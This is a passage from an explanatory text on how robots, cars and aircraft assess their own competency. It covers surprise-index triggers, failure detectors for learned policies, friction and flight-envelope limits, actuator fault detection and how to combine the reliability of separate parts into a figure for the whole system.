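2. The planner estimates how long the rest of the task would take if every assumption held. In the maze, this is 4 seconds for each straight segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by the robot's top speed.
3. The software searches the records of past runs for the moments when the checks gave the most similar results. For each one, it looks up how many times longer than planned the rest of that run took.
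4. It multiplies the planned time by each of these factors and adds the time already spent. The closest matches count for more.

Suppose the robot has been driving for 40 seconds, the plan needs another 32, and the limit is 100 (the numbers are invented). Three past moments have factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 3, with weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Multiplying the remaining 32 seconds by each factor and adding the 40 already driven gives total times of about 75, 88 and 136 seconds. The first two are within the limit and their weights add up to 80 percent, so the robot reports an 80 percent chance of arriving in time.

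Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, with varying amounts of camera noise, camera distortion, wheel drift and speed changes. Runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. After training on two of the mazes, the method could distinguish successful runs from failures early in runs through the other two. A predictor that used only the robot's progress so far needed more of the run to do as well.

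The real robot was a Sawyer arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. Cao and colleagues trained the predictor on 30 runs and tested it on 30 more, altering the camera's settings in two-thirds of them. The results were similar to those in the maze. When they changed the camera's hue and brightness 54 seconds into a run, the predicted chance of success quickly fell, and the robot did fail.

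### Assumptions that nobody listed

Israelsen and colleagues object that capturing and validating every assumption behind an algorithm is generally very difficult, and the experiments support this. Neither team wrote a check for whether the overhead camera was in the right place, because this was too hard to test. In another simulation by Cao and colleagues, a robot in a grid world began hitting walls frequently after step 29. No check covered collisions, and the predictor that relied on the assumption checks did not respond until step 36.

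Predictions can also stay wrong when the designers have listed the assumption that fails. In one run with the Sawyer arm, a person moved each block away just as the arm reached for it. The designers had written a check for moving objects, but it malfunctioned, so the predictor kept forecasting success while the arm closed on empty space. In one maze run, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checks detected the problem, but none of the training runs had included so much drift, and the robot kept predicting for a long time that it would arrive.

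Cao and colleagues address this by adding progress checks, such as the robot's average speed or the number of blocks in place. These respond to any cause of delay, including causes nobody thought of. In the run with the moving blocks, they led the robot to predict failure within 30 to 40 seconds. However, they are slow because a delay has to build up first, and they keep indicating a problem for a while after it is gone. Using both kinds of check seems clearly better than using either alone. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second predictor that estimates whether the first one is right.

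The checks also take a lot of work. The maze robot's own programs took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Gautam and colleagues found that a shorter list of checks could do nearly as well, and that the sensor checks alone gave good results for the effort. But the faults in their tests were camera and wheel faults, and the list had a check for each. A short list may do worse on faults the designer did not choose.

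Violations also tend to occur together. Camera noise often made the robot report that its wheels were malfunctioning, because it estimated its motion from the camera image. This does little harm to arrival-time forecasts, but a dispatcher who read the list of failed checks might send someone to repair the wheels.

### The surprise index

A robot that already simulates its task has another option, which needs no list of assumptions. The simulations predict where the robot should be at each moment, so it can compare those predictions with what its sensors measure. This running comparison is the model quality assessment, a working version of the model-validity factor in Israelsen and colleagues' framework. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, base it on the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than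 the one that occurred:

surprise index of *e* = Σ *p*(*x*), summed over all outcomes *x* with *p*(*x*) < *p*(*e*)

Suppose the parcel robot's model gives these probabilities for the next few seconds in a corridor:

| What happens | Predicted probability | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves at full speed | 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40 |
| It moves slowly | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
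| It stops | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| It slides sideways | 0.05 | 0 |

Despite the name, a low index means a big surprise. If the robot stops, the index is 0.05, because only the sideways slide was less likely.

For a quantity that follows a bell curve, such as a position, the index is the probability of a value further from the predicted average than the one observed. It is 0.32 at one standard deviation, 0.05 at about two and 0.003 at three.

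If the model gives two outcomes equal probability and rules out all others, the index is 0, meaning maximum surprise, whichever one occurs, because no possible outcome is less likely. For example, if a robot's model predicts left and right turns with equal probability, either turn would register as maximally surprising. Bell curves avoid this problem.

### Event-triggered assessment, step by step

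Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir use the index to decide when to rerun the slow forecast. They call the algorithm event-triggered generalized outcome assessment, and it has two parts. Before departure, the robot:

1. takes its world model, the task, the user's standard, a threshold δ and a list of variables to monitor;
2. simulates the task from its starting point;
3. stores the predicted values of each variable for every time step;
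4. computes the outcome score from the same simulations;
5. reports the score to the operator.

Then, at each time step of the task, it:

1. measures its current state;
2. looks up what the stored simulations predicted for this moment;
3. computes the surprise index for each monitored variable and keeps the lowest;
4. carries on if the lowest index is above δ;
5. otherwise simulates the rest of the task from where it is now, replaces the stored predictions, and computes and reports a new outcome score.

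Taking the lowest value prevents good agreement on one variable from hiding a large error in another. If the robot's position along the corridor has an index of 0.40 and its sideways position has an index of 0.03, the model quality is 0.03.

Even with a perfect model, the choice of threshold affects how often the robot makes unnecessary forecasts. In the corridor example with δ at 0.05, a stop or a slide would trigger a new forecast, which would happen 15 percent of the time. The 2023 pseudocode triggers a forecast when the index is at or below the threshold. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, describes triggering one only when the index is below the threshold, which would cut the rate to 5 percent. Monitoring more variables raises the rate. With three independent, normally distributed variables, each with an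 index below 0.05 one time in twenty, about 14 percent of checks would trigger an unnecessary forecast.

The 2023 paper tested the algorithm on a simulated rover that had to deliver cargo to one of three places without hitting too many craters. The rover monitored how many craters and dust zones were in view, so it could notice a change before driving into it. When the map stayed accurate, the rover did no better than one that made a single forecast at the start. When the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps, it made significantly more deliveries than the other rover because it could switch to another destination. Its confidence rose again when obstacles disappeared.

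### How the threshold trades accuracy for computation

In the 2024 paper, a wheeled robot drove across a space of 4 by 10 metres, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. The researchers either gave its model accurate information about a rough patch, left the patch out of the model, or blocked the path with an obstacle the model did not contain. In the laboratory, the rough patch was a set of sandbags and the obstacle was a cardboard box. These are the average model quality scores over 20 runs of each kind:

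| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes the rough patch | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected rough patch | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is the same in both, but the real sandbags lowered the score much less than the simulated patch did. A threshold tuned in simulation might therefore trigger less often on the real machine.

The scores in the top row also look too high. If the model's predicted spread matched the robot's actual errors, the index of a bell-curve variable would average 0.5, and the lowest of several would average less. A score near 0.9 suggests that the model predicted far larger errors than occurred. In their threshold experiment, the researchers did set a minimum spread of about a metre, to stop an overconfident model from triggering constantly. As a result, the robot has to be about two metres off course before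 the index falls below 0.05, in a space only four metres wide.

The team measured the trade-off between accuracy and computation only in simulation. They tried seven thresholds, from 0 (a single forecast before departure) to 1 (a new forecast at nearly every step), on a route with a rough patch followed by a wall. Higher thresholds made the reported confidence more accurate (threshold and error had a correlation of −0.75) but increased computing time (a correlation of 0.86). Checking the index took 3 milliseconds, while rerunning the forecast took 46 seconds on average.

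Forty-six seconds is very long for a drive meant to take at most 60. The researchers left assessment time out of the driving time, which makes sense for comparing thresholds, but a robot in traffic could not ignore it. They measured accuracy by comparing each reported score with the score the robot would have computed by rerunning its forecast at every step, not with how often the robot reached its goal.

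Conlon and colleagues conclude that a threshold close to zero is a good compromise, but that the choice should depend on the mission. A Mars rover might use a high threshold to catch problems early, while a food delivery robot might use a low one to avoid needless delays.

The team ran ten demonstrations on the real robot with a threshold of 0.05. In each, someone put a box in the robot's way. The robot stopped, its measured position fell behind the predicted one, and the index triggered a new forecast of "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered the robot around the box remotely and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the display meant and what was about to happen, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together but tell us little about how operators would use them.

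The new forecast was right because the robot's model now contained the box. The software added an obstacle to the model whenever the camera recognised a printed tag, and the box had one. Without the tag, the robot would have detected that it was not moving, simulated an open path from where it stood, and reported high confidence again. The doughnut truck would have the same problem with the ambush, because a gang that sat still for ten minutes would be flagged as a surprise but the new forecast would be about as optimistic as the old one. A dispatcher should therefore be more suspicious when the index is low but the forecast has not changed, which is a reason to show both.

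### Learned robot policies

Many newer robots have no separate model of the world to check. Instead, a neural network trained on recordings of people doing the task turns camera images directly into the next second or so of movement. Vision-language-action models are large networks of this kind that also take written instructions. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks they had trained on, but in only 30 to 60 percent of attempts at new ones.

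*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called FIPER that needs no examples of failure. It combines two signals: how unfamiliar the camera images are compared with those from successful runs, and how much uncertainty there is in the network's choice of movement. The network can produce many different movements for the same image, so FIPER samples a batch of them and measures their entropy, which is high when the movements vary widely.

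Entropy works better here than the ordinary spread. A robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may produce half its samples on the far left and half on the far right. Their spread is large, but they fall into two groups, so their entropy is only 1 bit. If the samples were scattered evenly over eight directions, their entropy would be 3 bits, and the robot would probably have no workable plan.

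FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene that the robot handles well therefore shouldn't cause an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The results depended heavily on the rule and the type of threshold:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of a correct alarm |
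|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run |
| Both signals, time-varying band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Römer and colleagues prefer the first rule, which gave the best balance of accuracy and early detection. Its false alarm rate of 35 percent is high for a person who has to respond to the alarms. If 10 runs in 100 fail, the detector would catch about 9 of them and interrupt about 32 good runs. Only about one alarm in five would be real, which could make the detector a nuisance on a mature system. If half the runs fail, as often happens when a robot attempts a new task, about 72 percent of the alarms would be real, and the detector could be quite useful.

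Designers usually set these thresholds with conformal prediction, a way to limit false alarms using only a set of successful runs. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is like the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20.

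The guarantee depends on the new run being like the old ones. FIPER's band and constant thresholds have this guarantee, with a target false-alarm rate between 1 and 10 percent, but they raised false alarms in 16 and 13 percent of successful runs, probably because the researchers had deliberately changed the conditions in many of the test runs. FIPER's most sensitive threshold has no guarantee. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses deliberately altered situations to make detectors more robust when conditions shift.

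*SAFE* detects failures from the robot network's internal activity. When a vision-language-action model is failing, its internal numbers tend to fall in the same region whatever the task. A small second network, trained on both successes and failures, turns them into a running failure score in under a millisecond. On simulated tasks outside the detector's training set, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative and 50 percent for guessing. *SAFE* also includes 60 runs of each of 13 tasks on a real arm. In two of the failures shown, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

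An alarm like that reports a failure instead of predicting one, and the usual statistics can hide the difference. FIPER's 30 percent is the average alarm time as a share of the longest allowed run. It doesn't show how long before the mistake the alarm came. An early alarm also counts as a correct prediction if the run later fails for an unrelated reason. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares alarm times with the point at which a person judged that the failure began, and the surgical study counts only alarms at or after that point. Measuring from the start of the failure is more informative for anyone who has to step in.

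Even a timely alarm is useful only if someone can still act on it. An alarm raised when a glass is already falling may be accurate, but it doesn't help the operator. *RESCUE* (2026) tests whether recovery is still possible by restoring the robot to a saved state and measuring whether it can recover with different actions, and how much effort that takes.

### Language-model planners and asking for help

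Some robots use a language model to turn an instruction into a list of steps. An instruction can be unclear even when the robot and its surroundings are as expected, and the robot should then ask for clarification. Conformal prediction can help it decide when to ask. The designer collects past instructions with known correct steps and finds a probability cut-off that the correct step exceeds 90 percent of the time. The planner then keeps every option above the cut-off, and if more than one remains, it asks a person.

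Suppose a dispatcher tells the parcel robot to leave a parcel at reception, and the building has two reception desks. The planner gives the north desk 48 percent, the south desk 41 percent and the post room 11 percent. With a cut-off of 20 percent, both desks remain as options, so the robot asks which one to use. If the north desk had 85 percent, the robot would go there without asking. As with the failure detectors, the 90 percent holds only for instructions similar to the ones the designer collected. It also covers only the choice of step, so a robot that picks the right desk may still fail to reach it.

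A language model can also write the checks that took Gautam and colleagues so much code. *iAm.md* (2026) describes an agent that writes checks of whether a robot can do what someone asks, runs them, and revises them when an attempt exposes a false assumption. The agent uses a document that relates the objects on the robot's map to the robot itself. With the document, it completed its first task in 50 minutes and succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts to grasp an object. Without the document, it failed all 19 attempts and ran out of time at 110 minutes. The checks it had written after failures carried over to a second request, which took 94.5 minutes.

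This reduces the work of listing assumptions, but the agent still discovers many of them by failing. That is acceptable when an arm misses an object on a table, but not when a delivery robot encounters stairs, so somebody needs to write the check for stairs in advance.

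## Actuators and the physical limits of the machine

A delivery robot that detects stairs and correctly plans a route up the ramp beside them can still fail if its motors are too weak for the ramp. Suppose the robot weighs 40 kilograms, its motors can push with 60 newtons, and the ramp rises one metre in twelve (the numbers are invented). Climbing takes about 33 newtons when the robot is empty and 57 when it carries 30 kilograms. If wear reduces the motors' force by 10 percent, to 54 newtons, the robot can still climb empty but not with its load. Wear has then changed the robot's competency boundary, although its sensors and planner work as well as before.

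An actuator's boundary depends on physics, load, wear and damage. A designer can work out the effect of a load in advance, but a machine has to estimate wear, damage and the state of the ground while it operates.

### Braking and friction

A car can brake only as hard as its tyres can grip. The friction coefficient μ is the largest horizontal force the tyres can exert, divided by the weight on them. The car stops once friction has absorbed its energy of motion:

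½*mv*<sup>2</sup> = μ*mgd*, so *d* = *v*<sup>2</sup> / (2μ*g*)

Here *m* is the car's mass, *v* its speed, *d* the stopping distance and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), leaving out reaction time, the distances are:

- dry road, μ = 0.8: 400 / (2 × 0.8 × 9.81) ≈ 25 metres
- ice, μ = 0.1: 400 / (2 × 0.1 × 9.81) ≈ 204 metres

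A plan to start braking 50 metres before a crossing works on a dry road but fails on ice, even if the brakes work perfectly. The car therefore needs an estimate of μ, the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road, and errors in it matter most where grip is poor. If the estimate is 0.1 too high on the dry road, the car calculates a stopping distance of 23 metres but needs 25. On ice, the same error gives 102 metres when the car needs 204.

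Ordinary driving reveals little about μ. A car that slows gently, by 0.8 metres per second squared, uses a friction coefficient of about 0.08. This shows only that at least that much is available, which is true of both surfaces. The limit becomes visible when the tyres start to slip and their force stops growing. Some methods look for small differences in slip during gentle driving, but *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) reports that these differences are noisy and don't always correspond to the available friction.

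Ojala compared several estimators on a simulated drive over patches of different friction. The basic ones, which updated their estimate continuously, were wrong by 0.26 to 0.29 on average. They were also badly overconfident, as their reported error ranges contained the true value only 8 to 38 percent of the time, when they should have contained it about 68 percent of the time. Other versions ignored the tyre data whenever slip was too small to indicate the friction limit, which accounted for most of their improvement. Their average errors were 0.10 to 0.14, and their ranges contained the true value about 90 percent of the time.

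Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, reduced the average error to 0.05 by analysing the whole drive afterwards and using only the moments of high slip. The result comes too late for the car that recorded the data, but it could warn the next one. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply to reveal the friction limit, and Ojala expects worse results from normal driving. Even an error of 0.05 is large on ice, where estimating a friction coefficient of 0.10 as 0.15 would give a predicted stopping distance of 136 metres instead of 204.

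### The safe flight envelope

The equivalent boundary for an aircraft is the safe flight envelope, the set of states from which a pilot can still keep the aircraft under control. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, in *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, describe a state by the airspeed and the angle of climb or descent. They compute two envelopes:

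- The **trim envelope** contains the states in which the aircraft can fly steadily, with the forces on it in balance.
- The **manoeuvring envelope** also includes states that the aircraft can reach from steady flight and safely return from. Aircraft often leave the trim envelope without danger, especially while descending.

Stalling sets the lower speed limit. A wing produces more lift as its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) increases, but beyond a certain angle the airflow breaks away and lift collapses. Banking also uses up lift, because a tilted wing directs part of it sideways. In level flight, the steepest possible bank φ satisfies

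cos φ = weight / maximum lift at the current speed

At 20 percent above its stall speed, an aircraft's maximum lift is 1.44 times its weight, so it can bank to about 46 degrees in a level turn. If ice removes a fifth of the wing's maximum lift, the limit falls to about 30 degrees, and the aircraft would stall in steeper turns that it could have flown without ice.

Conventional cockpit displays take their speed limits from stored tables that depend only on the flap setting, so ice does not change them. Lombaerts and colleagues' software recomputes the limits in flight:

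1. It estimates the aircraft's current lift, drag and pitching behaviour from its motion sensors (about 20 milliseconds).
2. It tests a grid of speeds and angles, and keeps those at which the aircraft could fly steadily (80 milliseconds).
3. It works out which other states the aircraft could reach and recover from (2 seconds).

The same calculation can account for some kinds of damage. In the simulated airliner, a stabilizer (the tail surface that keeps the nose level) stuck at 8 degrees reduced the top speed in level flight from 180 to 100 metres per second. At higher speeds the elevator, the movable flap behind the stabilizer, could not move far enough to hold the nose down.

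### Airline crews with updated limits

Ten crews of two airline pilots flew this airliner in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each crew flew with ordinary displays and with new ones. The new displays marked the recomputed limits on the airspeed, vertical speed and bank scales, in amber for caution and red for danger. They also showed the predicted flight path and warned of limits the aircraft was about to reach, so the study can't isolate the effect of marking the limits on the scales.

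In one scenario, ice built up on the wings during an approach. With ordinary displays, six of the ten crews went past the true limits without knowing it. These limits included a 2-degree safety buffer in angle of attack, so the aircraft had not necessarily stalled. With the new displays, crews extended the flaps at higher speeds and kept significantly larger margins.

The results were much weaker with the stuck stabilizer, where crews had to abandon a landing and climb away. Six crews kept the elevator further from its limit with the new displays, three let it get closer, and one showed little difference. Crews also kept better speed and climb margins on their second attempt, whichever displays they had used first. Sometimes the elevator went past its safety limit while speed and climb rate were within theirs. Lombaerts and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the software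 computes the elevator limit for steady flight, and a plane abandoning a landing is not in steady flight.

The researchers did not explain the failures beforehand because they wanted to see whether the new limits were intuitive. Only a few participants understood why the maximum speed had dropped. Others were perplexed, and one crew blamed a software error, although the cockpit had displayed a message about the stabilizer at the start. That crew put too little trust in a justified limit, probably because nothing on the speed scale connected it to the message. Pilots rated the airspeed limits most useful, followed by those for bank and vertical speed.

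### Flight instructors with an icing display

*Development, Implementation, and Pilot Evaluation of a Model-Driven Envelope Protection System* (Martos, Ranaudo and colleagues, 2014) tested a display called ICEPro in a NASA simulator of a Twin Otter, a small commuter aircraft. The simulated ice protection had failed, which narrowed the safe speed range at both ends. Flying too slowly could stall the wing, while flying too fast with the flaps down could stall the tail and pitch the nose sharply down.

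ICEPro put two brackets on the attitude indicator, an upper one for wing stall and a lower one for tail stall. They changed from white to amber within 2 degrees of the limit and to red at the limit. The display also had ice-adjusted markers on the speed scale, messages about lost control or climb ability, and a drawing of the aircraft whose control surfaces changed colour as they became less effective.

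The pilots were 29 flight instructors, most of whom had never flown in ice. Fourteen used ordinary displays and 15 used ICEPro. Each flew three approaches, and every approach ended with an abandoned landing and an engine failure. These are the totals:

| Event | Ordinary displays | ICEPro |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warnings from the stick shaker | 266 | 271 |
| Wing stalls that triggered the stick pusher, which lowers the nose | 47 | 29 |
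| Series of tail stalls less than 5 seconds apart | 16 | 4 |
| Average length of such a series | 15 seconds | 9 seconds |

The reductions in wing and tail stalls were statistically significant. The benefit came with practice. The two groups had almost the same number of wing stalls on the first approach (12 and 13), but 19 and 6 on the third. The stall warnings are hard to compare because ICEPro adjusted the stick shaker for ice, so its pilots were warned with more margin left before a stall.

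Pilots with ICEPro held their approach speed less accurately. Martos and colleagues tested only for improvements, but a test in the opposite direction would have given a *p*-value of about 0.025, so the loss of accuracy is probably real. They suggest that these pilots prioritized control over precision, which is sensible near a stall. Reported workload did not measurably change.

The pilots liked the brackets, but many had trouble relating angle of attack to airspeed. More pilots than not found it confusing to see both the normal and the ice-adjusted speed markers. The pilots also saw no need to show the same messages on two screens.

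Some pilots disliked the "buzzing", small automatic movements of the control surfaces that let the software measure how well the aircraft responds. The software needs these movements because it can't measure the response when the controls are barely moving, just as a car can't measure friction while cruising. In later simulations without human pilots, it wrongly reported degraded roll control in calm air because the control movements were too small for a good estimate. The false message disappeared in turbulence, which forced larger corrections.

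All 29 pilots first practiced for about an hour and a half. A trial with two NASA test pilots had shown that a pilot without practice could easily crash, whichever display they used. The results therefore apply to people who already know what ice does and what the brackets mean, unlike the airline crews who had to work out the stabilizer limit for themselves. Neither study reports a measure of trust. A separate icing experiment examined trust, using a decision aid that displayed its confidence.

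Other researchers have tried to convey the limits through forces on the control stick. *Supplementing haptic feedback through the visual display of flight envelope boundaries* reports that pilots did not always understand what the forces meant, and adds visual markers showing the limits and the direction and strength of the force. The flight controls could also enforce the updated envelope, as in Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues' *Design and piloted simulator evaluation of adaptive safe flight envelope protection algorithm* (2017). This leaves the pilot less to do, but a wrong estimate of the envelope could restrict a healthy aircraft.

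### Detecting weak motors, joints and propellers

A robot can detect a weak actuator by comparing what it commanded with what happened. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value *h* between 0 and 1:

executed action = *h* × commanded action

If a motor receives a command for 10 newton-metres of torque and delivers 6, its health is 0.6. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Zhang et al., 2026) notes that a single reading is often not enough to identify a fault, since a healthy leg that hits a kerb also moves less than expected. The paper's neural network therefore estimates health from the last ten steps, and the controller uses the estimate to shift work to stronger joints.

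In simulation, a robot arm with weakened joints stacked one cube on another in 27 percent of attempts when its controller used these estimates, compared with 11 percent for a controller that had trained with weak joints but had no estimates. The estimates helped a lot, but the arm still failed in nearly three-quarters of attempts, so a robot that has adapted to a fault shouldn't report that it is back to normal. Zhang and colleagues never weakened the gripper, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a failing grip.

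*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The software identified a faulty leg joint within about 0.05 seconds, then kept the robot from leaning on that leg as it reached for things. In simulations with no power in one joint, the robot finished without falling in 81 percent of trials on average, compared with 29 percent for an ordinary controller. The figure was 67 percent for a front calf joint and 90 percent for a rear hip, so users need a warning that names the failed joint. The software estimates the probability that each joint is faulty, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate how much strength each joint has left, which is more useful for deciding whether to continue.

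On drones, *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) combines each motor's reported speed with an estimate of lost thrust. If a motor turns too slowly, the fault is in the motor, while normal speed with low thrust suggests a damaged propeller. *Data-Driven Estimation of Quadrotor Motor Efficiency via Residual Minimization* (2025) estimates motor efficiency by comparing the measured flight path with a predicted one, but has so far done this only in simulation.

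Huang, Zhu and Kopsaftopoulos (2026), in *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis*, flew a six-rotor drone outdoors after trimming 2 to 10 millimetres from one of its 300-millimetre propellers at a time. Their software predicts each reading of the drone's standard motion sensors from the previous ones, and raises an alarm when the prediction errors are too large to be chance. The threshold allows one false alarm in 1,000 tests. A model built from four seconds of flight gave some false alarms, but one that combined 20 stretches of flight detected nearly all the damage and seldom flagged a healthy propeller.

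Detection was difficult partly because the flight controller compensates for damage and keeps the drone steady, which hides that the drone has less thrust in reserve for a gust of wind. The team flew each combination of motor and damage only once, and took training and test data from the same flights, so differences in the weather may have made some of the damage easier to detect. A user would also need to know how the damage affects what the drone can do. A propeller missing 2 millimetres may need replacing after the flight without being a reason to land now.

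### Measuring actuator, sensor and planner limits

Of the three kinds of part, actuators have the limits that are easiest to measure directly:

| Part | What to compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator | The command and the response | The limit shows only when the machine works close to it |
| Sensor | The reading and a known value, or another sensor's reading | A known value is rarely available in use, and sensors can share an error |
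| Planner | The predicted results and the user's standard | The prediction depends on a model that may be wrong |

An engineer can measure physical quantities such as friction, thrust and torque without knowing what the user wants. The user's task matters only when the engineer decides whether the measured value is enough, as with the worn motors that could drive the machine up the ramp empty but not loaded. Planners have no comparable quantity, because a plan that works well for one customer may mean a late delivery for another.

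The measurement still relies on sensors, so a faulty sensor can make a working motor look weak, as camera noise did with the maze robot's wheels. Measuring can also be risky, since the surest way to find the limit is to reach it. The parcel robot could measure its grip by braking hard on an empty stretch of pavement before it comes to a road. That result wouldn't apply to the wet marble in the lobby, so the robot would have to test its brakes again there, preferably while no one is nearby.

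## Combining the parts into a limit for the whole system

A dispatcher who has separate scores for the parcel robot's sensors, planner and actuators still needs to know whether the parcel will arrive. Suppose the robot finds its position well enough in 95 percent of deliveries, the planner produces a workable route in 90 percent, and the wheels and brakes follow the route in 99 percent (the numbers are invented). Multiplying the three gives

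0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85

This is correct if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one part makes failures of the others neither more nor less likely. If nobody knows how the failures are related, and a delivery needs all three parts, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.90. In 100 deliveries, the sensors fail 5 times, the planner 10 times and the actuators once. If no two failures happen in the same delivery, they spoil 16 deliveries and 84 succeed. If the sensors and actuators fail only in deliveries where the planner fails too, 90 succeed. In general:

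- lowest possible success rate = (sum of the scores) − (number of parts − 1), or 0 if that is negative
- highest possible success rate = the lowest of the scores

The range is narrow here because all three parts are reliable. If each part worked only 70 percent of the time, multiplying would give 34 percent for the whole system, but the system could work anywhere from 10 to 70 percent of the time.

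### When one condition affects several parts

Averages cause more trouble than the width of that range. Suppose it rains during a fifth of deliveries. Drops on the lens degrade the camera, people sheltering in doorways block the planner's routes, and the wheels slip. Within each kind of weather, the failures are independent:

| Part | Dry | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
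| Planner | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Actuators | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The product of the averages, 0.85, is close to the true average of 0.86, but it is a poor forecast for any particular day. Rain is a common cause, a single condition that makes several parts more likely to fail. The dispatcher should instead multiply the parts' scores for today's weather.

Many of the scores are not probabilities, so they can't be multiplied together. The outcome score can be negative, for example, and a protection level is a distance. An engineer first has to work out how often each part meets the standard that the delivery requires.

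There is a way to multiply without assuming independence, which is to measure each part only in runs where the earlier parts worked:

P(all work) = P(sensors work) × P(planner works, if the sensors did) × P(actuators work, if both did)

If the 0.90 and 0.99 come from such runs, 0.85 is exact for the mix of conditions in the test. A planner's score from a simulation with perfect positions is only an approximation, because real positions are slightly off even when the sensors are working.

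Parts that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. Suppose the robot's position estimate is accurate to 30 centimetres, its wheels stay within 30 centimetres of the route, and its planner keeps 50 centimetres away from walls. The two errors can add up to 60 centimetres and put the robot into a wall.

Timing can cause similar trouble. *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (Costello and Xu) describes trials of an autonomous helicopter that flew US Marine Corps resupply missions. On at least two flights, the safety pilot had to take over because the helicopter was heading dangerously close to trees. The test team then added a delay before the helicopter started moving, to give its computers more time to process the sensor data, and saw no further problems with its paths. Separate tests of the sensors and the planner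 could easily have missed this timing problem.

Costello and Xu therefore looked for the limit of the whole system. In a simulation, an autonomous aircraft combined readings from several sensors to track a threatening aircraft. They degraded the sensors, derived equations that predict how far the combined track is from the true position, and asked experts how large an error would make a pilot's decision unsound. This turns a judgement about decisions into a limit on sensor error that a designer can test. The limit holds only for that scenario and depends on which experts they asked.

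### Backups and shared faults

The robot could have two ways to find its position, each of which fails in 5 percent of deliveries. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25 percent of deliveries. If we don't know how the failures are related, the figure could be as high as 5 percent, in which case the backup would never help.

Common causes therefore have opposite effects in the two arrangements. When a delivery needs every part, shared failures fall in the same deliveries and spoil fewer of them. When one part backs up another, shared failures are the ones that defeat the backup. If a tenth of each positioning method's failures have a shared cause, such as a power fault, then

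P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.7 percent

This is nearly three times the independent figure, and most of it comes from the shared cause. Making each method more reliable on its own would help much less than giving the two methods separate power supplies. The position check on the *Royal Majesty* had the same weakness.

For cars, *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) proposes running a simpler monitor alongside the main perception software. It checks the sensors and whether detected objects move in physically plausible ways. A lorry that jumps 20 metres sideways between two images is probably an error. The laws of motion are a good independent check because they are the same in fog as in sunshine. However, the motion check can't reveal an object that the car has never detected, because there is no path to check.

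In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) look for faults across a car's whole perception system. They recreated realistic failures in a driving simulator, using Baidu's Apollo driving software. Their monitors outperformed the baselines, needed very little extra computation and might have prevented accidents.

### Errors that do not matter for the task

A monitor that reports every perception fault would raise many alarms about faults that make no difference. Failing to detect another vehicle could be fatal if that vehicle is in the car's path, but it is harmless if the car's path will never come near it.

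*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a monitor that weighs faults by their effect on the car's plan:

1. A detector finds a probable perception failure.
2. The software generates plausible alternative scenes, such as one that includes the missing vehicle.
3. A risk estimator compares the risk of the current plan in the perceived scene with its risk in the alternatives.
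4. The monitor triggers only if the failure adds a significant risk.

Suppose the plan has a 0.1 percent chance of a collision in the scene the car perceives (the numbers are invented). If the missing vehicle is on the far side of a barrier, the chance is still 0.1 percent in the alternative scene, and the monitor does not trigger. If the vehicle may be stopped in the car's own lane, the chance rises to 40 percent and the monitor triggers.

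This seems the right quantity for a warning, because drivers care about the risk to the journey rather than the number of recognition errors. Calculating it requires a detector that can detect the fault and a scene generator that produces the dangerous possibility. It can also change quickly. A missed car in the next lane is harmless until the plan includes overtaking, so the software has to repeat the comparison whenever the plan changes.

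### The operational design domain

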